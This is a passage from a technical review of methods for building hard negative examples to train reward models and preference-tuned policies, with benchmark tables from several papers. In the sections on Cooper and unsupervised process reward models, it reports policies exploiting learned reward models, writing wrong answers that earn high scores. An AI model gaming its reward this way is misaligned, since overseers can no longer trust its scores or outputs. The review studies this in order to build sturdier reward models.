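| Qwen-Plus, as judge | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5, as judge | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

The Llama-based Skywork model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench but only 65.9% here, so a reward model that detects subtle errors in short answers can still miss them in an agent's work. Safety refusals were the hardest part for the single-score models, which scored between 49% and 59%. That part has only 51 pairs, and its rejected records are on average almost twice as long as the chosen ones, so a preference for longer records could explain some of the failures.

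These results do not show which source of negatives is hardest to reject, because they report accuracy by type of task and not separately for natural failures, edits and rule-based damage. "Hard" planning refers to the length and complexity of the task, not to how close the two records are in quality.

### Wrong solutions trained to convince

A developer can also train a model to produce hard negatives. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, did this for mathematics, where an automatic check can confirm that an answer is wrong. They used reinforcement learning with the following reward:

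| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proper format, wrong answer | 1, plus bonuses for a high reward-model score and coherent reasoning |
| Proper format, correct answer | A bonus for coherent reasoning only |
| Improper format | −1 |

In one example, the reward model scored a correct solution 3.21, an ordinary wrong one −3.13 and a convincing wrong one from the trained generator 3.34. If each wrong solution were paired with the correct one to train that reward model, the ordinary one would have a weight of 0.002 and the convincing one a weight of 0.53, about 300 times as much. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

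Di and colleagues used these solutions as rejected answers in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with the score β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before DPO, and β is a constant. The policies had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

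| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

The convincing solutions beat the ordinary ones on all three policies, but their gain over reinforcement learning alone was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 2.03 points matches the gap to a different baseline, a policy fine-tuned on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning.

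The ablations (runs that remove one part of the method) give stronger evidence for checking labels. In these runs, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with DPO, without the earlier reinforcement learning, and evaluated by its average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Rejected solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.3 |
| Full reward | 34.5 |
| Without the reward-model bonus | 32.3 |
| Without the check that the answer is wrong | 27.0 |

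Without the wrongness check, the generator can earn a high reward by writing correct solutions, and DPO then trains the policy to avoid them. Di and colleagues say that such pairs provide no useful contrast, but the policy fell six points below its untrained score, which suggests that the pairs do harm. They don't report how many of the solutions were correct, so the result can't be compared with the formula for ε. Dropping the reward-model bonus also left the policy slightly worse than before training, so in this experiment the negatives had to be both convincing and wrong to help.

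### Which reward levels to pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied difficulty more systematically. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from a policy and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. From these they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations (SD) either side of it. Pairing these seven levels in every possible way gave 21 DPO training sets, which they tried on four policies. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the sets whose chosen answer was the highest-scoring one.

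| Rejected answer | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 SD below mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 SD below mean | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 SD above mean | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 SD above mean | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

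Xiao and colleagues recommend rejected answers that score about two standard deviations below the mean, or simply the lowest-scoring of five random samples. That level was best for all four policies in this table, but on the Llama instruct model it barely beat rejected answers at the mean. It is clearer that pairs with the closest scores do badly, and that the very worst answer isn't the best choice either.

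They report that the training loss hardly fell for the closest pairs, and they assume this was because the policy could not tell the answers apart. Wrong labels would have much the same effect on the loss. If ArmoRM ordered 40% of such pairs wrongly, the lowest average loss without memorising individual pairs would be 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a model that had learned nothing.

Their explanation for the weak results with the lowest-scoring answer is less convincing. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest of 200 scores, about 6.5 standard deviations by their formula, leaves the loss too flat to learn from. But the gap is in ArmoRM's scores, which DPO uses only to select the pairs. DPO's own score is zero for every answer at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. On the two prompts they plot, ArmoRM's standard deviation is also at most 0.01, so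 the gap would be only about 0.06 even if its scores did enter the loss. The results may instead be weak because the worst of 200 answers fails in some unusual way that the policy would seldom repeat.

### Why a reward model may need different negatives

DPO results may not carry over to reward models. A policy has to write good answers, and it gains little from learning to avoid a failure it almost never produces. A reward model has to rank whatever a policy gives it, including strange answers that turn up in a large sample or late in reinforcement learning. It may therefore still need some easy negatives, because near misses alone would not teach it to reject gibberish, just as edited answers alone do not teach it to reject off-topic ones.

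Easy pairs may also lose their weight much sooner in reward model training than in policy training. Xiao and colleagues set β to 0.01 for three of their four policies. To reach a margin of 2, such a policy has to increase the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by a factor of e^200. A reward model only has to score the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one.

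The chosen answers also matter more in DPO, because the policy learns what to write from them. With the rejected answer fixed at two standard deviations below the mean, moving the chosen answer from the mean to the maximum raised the Llama instruct policy's win rate from 38.8% to 48.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs would mostly learn to imitate ArmoRM, which supplied the labels. Di and colleagues could have tested the question more directly by retraining their reward model on the convincing wrong solutions that it scored so highly, but they did not.

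### Separating difficulty from label error

A decisive experiment would train one reward model for each of several difficulty levels of rejected answers, with the same prompts and chosen answers throughout. A separate reward model should set the levels, since the margins of a model in training keep changing. People or an automatic checker would then measure the share of wrong labels at each level.

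Each difficulty level needs two training runs with equal numbers of pairs, one using unfiltered pairs and one using only verified pairs. Comparing the verified runs across levels would show how difficulty affects the reward model, and comparing the two runs within a level would show how much label errors harm it. Mathematics is the easiest place to start, because a checker can verify the answers and a generator like that of Di and colleagues can supply the hardest rejected answers. The test set should include both a policy's ordinary mistakes and crude failures, in case training on near misses makes a reward model worse at rejecting nonsense.

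If σ(−margin) − ε is a fair guide, hard negatives should do best in the verified runs. In the unverified runs, they should do worse than moderate negatives only if roughly 40% or more of the hard negatives' labels are wrong, or if the errors follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

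## Whether the learned score helps select or train a model

Manufactured negatives can help both to train a policy and to select its answers. Fan and colleagues' web continuations slightly improved reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues' borrowed responses and Srivastava and colleagues' edits improved best-of-N selection. But a policy rarely answers a question with unrelated text, and its mistakes seldom consist of one swapped word, so some researchers take the rejected answers from the policy itself.

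### Why the policy's habits cancel out

Suppose a developer samples many answers to one prompt from a policy, has a checker mark each as right or wrong, and pairs right answers with wrong ones. Let π(y) be how often the policy writes answers of type y, such as long answers in a chatty style, and let c(y) be the share of those answers that the checker passes. Answers of that type then appear among the chosen in proportion to π(y)c(y) and among the rejected in proportion to π(y)(1 − c(y)). The density ratio gives

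s(y) = log [c(y) / (1 − c(y))] + constant.

How often the policy uses a style cancels out of the score, so chatty and plain answers get the same score if they pass at the same rate. A style that is more common among correct answers still raises the score, but it is then useful evidence about this policy's answers. Best-of-N selection needs this comparison because it chooses among several answers by one policy to the same prompt.

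As with other judged pairs, the score inherits any blind spots in the labels.

### The best and worst of 64 answers

A developer without a checker can use an existing reward model to rank the answers. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a base reward model on half of a human-labelled dataset, then sampled 64 answers from the policy for each remaining prompt. The base model compared the answers two at a time in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model, which scores each answer individually, on equal parts of human pairs and best–worst pairs.

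A judge labels these pairs but only has to separate the extremes. The next table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the reward model's pick from 64 summaries beats a single summary from the policy, according to a separate model trained on held-out human judgments.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on human-judged pairs (%) | Win rate of the selected summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
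| Half of the human pairs | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Plus two random samples, ordered by the base model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Plus the best sample against a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Plus the best sample against the worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Sampling from the policy did not help when the base model had to rank two random samples, because it made too many mistakes. Pairing the best sample with a random one lowered accuracy but improved selection.

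Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's estimate of the win probability is never wrong by more than ε, the best–worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. With ε = 0.1, that is 80%. The proof assumes that, for some pair of possible answers, one is certain to beat the other. The condition on ε is also demanding, because a base model that orders 72.5% of human pairs correctly may still be badly wrong about a few answers, and searching 64 samples for an extreme score tends to select those answers. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem up to N = 64, and the gains kept growing with N. However, Xiao and colleagues found that the worst sample was not the best rejected answer for training a policy with DPO.

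In West-of-N, discarding the pairs about which the base model was least confident improved the results further. Liu and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues used the opposite filter, discarding the pairs that a reward model already ordered with confidence. Each filter suits the source of its labels. West-of-N takes its labels from the base model, so low confidence means that a label may be wrong. The label of an edited pair comes from the edit itself, so the pairs a reward model is unsure about are worth training on.

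Pace and colleagues also added AI-labelled pairs and RLCD pairs (written under opposite instructions) to the same human data. West-of-N generally gave larger gains than either, although GPT-4 also rated the AI-labelled version highly on summaries and helpfulness. West-of-N also helped at least as much as doubling the number of human pairs, raising accuracy by up to 2.3 points compared with about 1. Pace and colleagues credit the use of the policy's own answers, but their comparison can't isolate that cause. Other models wrote the RLCD answers and the AI-labelled answers came from the original datasets, so the source of the answers changed along with the method. When Shen and colleagues used one model to produce every kind of pair, West-of-N scored below RLCD.

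However, Shen and colleagues measured accuracy, which may undervalue West-of-N. When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with samples from the policy after reinforcement learning, the gains in accuracy on human pairs shrank, but the reward model selected better answers. Removing the pairs that the policy was least likely to write also helped selection more than accuracy.

### Spotting one error and choosing among 16 captions

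Li and colleagues tested whether their edit-trained heads could select a policy's best caption. Qwen3-VL policies with 2 and 8 billion parameters wrote 16 captions per prompt for two sets of 500 prompts about photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects. An automatic check called CHAIR flagged captions that mentioned at least one object missing from the photograph. The table gives the percentage of captions flagged, so lower is better. A greedy caption is one the policy writes by always choosing the most likely next token.

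| Caption | Set 1, 2B policy | Set 1, 8B policy | Set 2, 2B policy | Set 2, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 34.6 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Selected by an edit-trained head (8B) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Selected by a head trained on the policy's errors (2B) | 31.2 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| The same, trained without pairs from set 2 | | | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| Best possible selection | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 |

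The captions that the edit-trained head selected averaged about 40%, compared with 39% for captions picked at random, even though the pools contained far better ones.

It could still detect errors. When Li and colleagues added copies of the captions to the pools, each with a single error, every scorer they tested ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the pool. Suppose those scores follow a bell curve, so that two captions picked at random differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. If one caption has one more error than another and their other differences shift the scores at random, the better caption would score higher only 58% to 78% of the time. Training never compares two different captions of the same photograph, so the head does not learn how much an error should count relative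 to their other differences.

Li and colleagues also edited captions in ways that kept them true, to separate a preference for truth from a preference for unedited text. The 2B head scored the original higher in 51% of these pairs and the 8B head in 29%. The untrained model, which ranks captions by their likelihood, ranked the original higher in 91%. The heads had therefore not simply learned to mark down edited text, a serious concern with edited negatives. The 8B head's preference for the edited versions is still a bias unrelated to truth. Its scores rise with length, so longer rewrites could explain the bias, but this is a guess.

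Edit-trained heads were more useful on questions with a definite answer, at least when the policy was often confidently wrong. On 500 hard questions about COCO images, taking the 8B policy's most common answer gave 66.8% accuracy, and selecting with the 2B head gave 77.6%. However, selecting by the untrained 2B model's likelihood gave 76.0%, and the 1.6-point difference is within the margin of error. On two standard question sets, MathVista and MMMU, the most common answer was more accurate than the head's choice by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

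### A head trained on the policy's errors

Li and colleagues tested the fourth view directly by training a head on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own outputs, each with a success and a failure on the same prompt. They labelled captions using CHAIR and responses to questions by comparing them with the known answers. The question responses made up 70% of the pairs.

The captions selected by the new head had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than greedy captions. The new head was worse than the 2B edit-trained head at judging other models' answers, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench against 66.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the training pairs, because the new head learned to compare one policy's successes and failures, while the benchmark mostly contrasts other models' responses, whose errors are close to those that edits produce.

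The 5.1-point figure is probably too high because the training pairs came from the same caption pools that Li and colleagues used for the test. The head trained without pairs from the second set gives a fairer estimate. It cut the rate on that set by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.9).

A more basic problem is that CHAIR supplied both the labels and the measurement. It recognises only a fixed list of objects, so a caption can score well by mentioning few of them, and it does not detect wrong colours or invented actions. A head that learned to prefer vague captions would therefore appear to succeed. Li and colleagues accept that they have shown fewer mentions of absent objects, not greater truthfulness in general, and suggest an independent test.

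The same method worked for generated images, where an object detector checked each picture for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. On 160 held-out prompts, a picture chosen at random from 12 passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with heads trained on pictures from edited prompts raised the pass rate by 2.5 points, and choosing with a head trained on 3,000 detector-labelled pairs raised it by 5.4 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Here too, the same detector labelled the training pairs and marked the test.

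A head may be able to get better at selecting answers without getting worse at judging them. The abstract reports that the head trained on policy errors scored lower on every reward benchmark, but it scored slightly higher on the reasoning part of one, at 53.9% against 53.3%. A run with the 4-billion-parameter model is more informative. A new head trained on 2,400 checker-labelled pairs scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench. When Li and colleagues continued training the edit-trained head on those pairs, it scored 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% from edits alone. That comparison covers only benchmark accuracy, but it suggests that a developer could train on edits first and then on the policy's errors.

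Training the policy gave weaker evidence than selecting from it. Li and colleagues ran DPO on three sets of pairs from the 2B policy.

| DPO pairs | Captions with an absent object (%) | Absent objects among all objects mentioned (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Labelled by the checkers | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| Best and worst according to the 8B edit-trained head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
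| Two random samples, in random order | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

The head's pairs did best on one measure and the checkers' pairs on the other. The head's lead may be partly due to shorter captions. Random pairs reduced the share of faulty captions almost exactly as much as checked pairs did. Li and colleagues conclude that they have not yet shown that the labels help train a policy.

### New negatives at every training step

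Reinforcement learning is a harder test than selection, because the policy changes in response to the score. A reward model trained on the original policy's errors may know nothing about the errors of the policy it is now training. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update both models together on mathematics problems with known answers. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem.
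2. The reward model reads the problem, the known answer and each solution, and gives the solution a score. These scores update the policy through GRPO.
3. A rule-based checker finds the solutions with the right final answer, and the program picks one of them at random as the chosen response.
4. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the checker still accepts the answer, the assistant tries again.
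5. The pair updates the reward model through the Bradley–Terry loss.

The policy's 16 solutions would often include wrong ones, but the checker can't reliably identify them. On a test set of 1,098 solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were right. It rejected 738, but 204 of those (28%) were also right, because it often can't read an answer in an unexpected format. The policy's rejected solutions would therefore include many false negatives. Rewritten solutions are safer because the assistant was trying to make them wrong. If one rewrite in ten accidentally stayed right, the checker's error rates would leave about 4% false negatives.

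Hong and colleagues trained two small policies with this method and compared it with two alternatives, the checker's verdict as the only reward and a fixed reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages do not match them.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
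| Checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Training with the fixed reward model greatly reduced the accuracy of both policies. For the Qwen policy, the paper reports an average of 38.9 and a 16% relative decrease, but the individual scores give a fall of 25 points, nearly half of the original accuracy. During training, the fixed model's rewards rose towards the maximum of 1 while accuracy on test problems fell sharply, so the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that received high rewards. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5.

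Accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of judging solutions, would not have predicted the 29-point gap between the Qwen policies trained with the two reward models. The fixed reward model scored 89.4%, and Cooper's stayed near 89.7% throughout training.

The updates clearly mattered, but it is less clear that the rewritten negatives did. Hong and colleagues' ablation compares continuous rewards with yes-or-no rewards, but does not compare rewritten solutions with the policy's own wrong ones. Retraining had already helped in Ziegler and colleagues' work, which used no rewritten answers. Cooper beat the checker alone by only about half a point on each policy, so most of its gain over the untrained policy was possible without a reward model.

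### Adding the reward model's own failures

A developer can also look for answers that the reward model scores wrongly before any policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model's scores to guide a language model towards good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. REFORM adds these answers to the original data with the intended labels and retrains the reward model. The bad answers become new rejected responses, and they are hard negatives because the reward model scored them too high.

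The method needs few new examples. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, it increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas adding borrowed responses, as Liu and colleagues did, would have increased it to 340,296. The researchers then tested the retrained model on answers they had altered by adding padding, repeating phrases, or changing spelling or capitals. On average, it performed better than both an ordinary reward model and one trained with borrowed responses, although its results were slightly worse when capitals were changed.

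Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops correspond to three and nine pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang then used the reward model for best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning and DPO. A language model rated the resulting answers as harmful as those obtained with the original reward model, or slightly less so. The gain in robustness therefore helped selection and training only slightly.

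Some of the new labels are questionable. The good answers with low scores include refusals full of garbled words, which a reader might also score low. The robustness test contains similar misspellings and odd capitals, so its results may overstate how well the method works. The researchers do not claim that the reward model is robust to every kind of change.

Retraining from scratch was important, because when Pathmanathan and Huang only continued training the existing reward model on the new examples, its accuracy on one dataset fell to 51.5%, close to chance. Cooper's reward model stayed accurate under constant updates, perhaps because its training pairs started from ordinary correct solutions rather than answers designed to fool it.

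### The need for a checker or judge

Manufactured negatives are already labelled, but someone has to find the policy's own mistakes before a reward model can learn from them. Li and colleagues could find them because COCO lists the objects in each photograph, and Hong and colleagues could because every problem had a known answer. No such check exists for an explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, or for whether a story is dull.

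A reliable checker therefore makes policy errors easy to label, but it also makes a reward model less necessary, because a developer can reward the policy for passing the check. Cooper's lead over the checker alone, for example, was only half a point. A learned score is more valuable when the checker works only on the training data. Li and colleagues' head needs object labels during training, but can then score captions of any photograph. Cooper's reward model, by contrast, still needs the known answer whenever it scores a solution.

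A judge can replace the checker on open-ended questions, but it makes mistakes. West-of-N reduces those mistakes by comparing only the best- and worst-scored answers, but it needs some preference data to train its base model. That data can be manufactured. When Pace and colleagues started from either AI-labelled or RLCD pairs instead of human ones, West-of-N still improved the reward model, though the gains were smaller where the starting labels were noisier. A developer with no annotators could therefore train a reward model on manufactured negatives first, then use it to find the policy's own good and bad answers.

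### Reward models that are useful without being the most accurate

In mathematics, a language model's own probabilities may be able to replace both the checker and the synthetic errors. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use no human labels or known answers to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

A language model reads a solution with a mark after each step and gives the probability that each step is correct. Suppose the probabilities for a three-step solution are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first error is then at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability of no error is the remaining 0.22. Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions into one prompt, so that the marked steps of earlier solutions serve as examples for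 later ones, and train the reward model to predict the error positions that are most probable under the language model.

In best-of-8 selection, the resulting reward model averaged 60.1% on three mathematics tests. Nine supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Because this comparison barely separates the models, matching the supervised ones is weak evidence of quality.

The researchers compared their unsupervised reward model with one trained on the same solutions with step labels from people, and the two differed much more clearly in reinforcement learning. On one 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, training with the supervised model collapsed within 50 steps because the policy learned to exploit the scores. Training with the unsupervised model ran to the end and raised average accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 52.6% when the reward was simply whether the final answer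 was right. On a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the unsupervised model reached 47.3% and the final-answer reward 43.2%, while the supervised model reached 45.8% before training collapsed. However, a general-purpose policy learned to exploit both reward models.

Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating the first error in a solution, and they conclude that accuracy is "an incomplete proxy for downstream utility". Their reinforcement learning results support this, as do Cooper's. Malik and colleagues found accuracy a better guide for best-of-N selection, but it did not predict which of Li and colleagues' heads would choose the better captions. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why their model is harder to exploit than its supervised counterpart.
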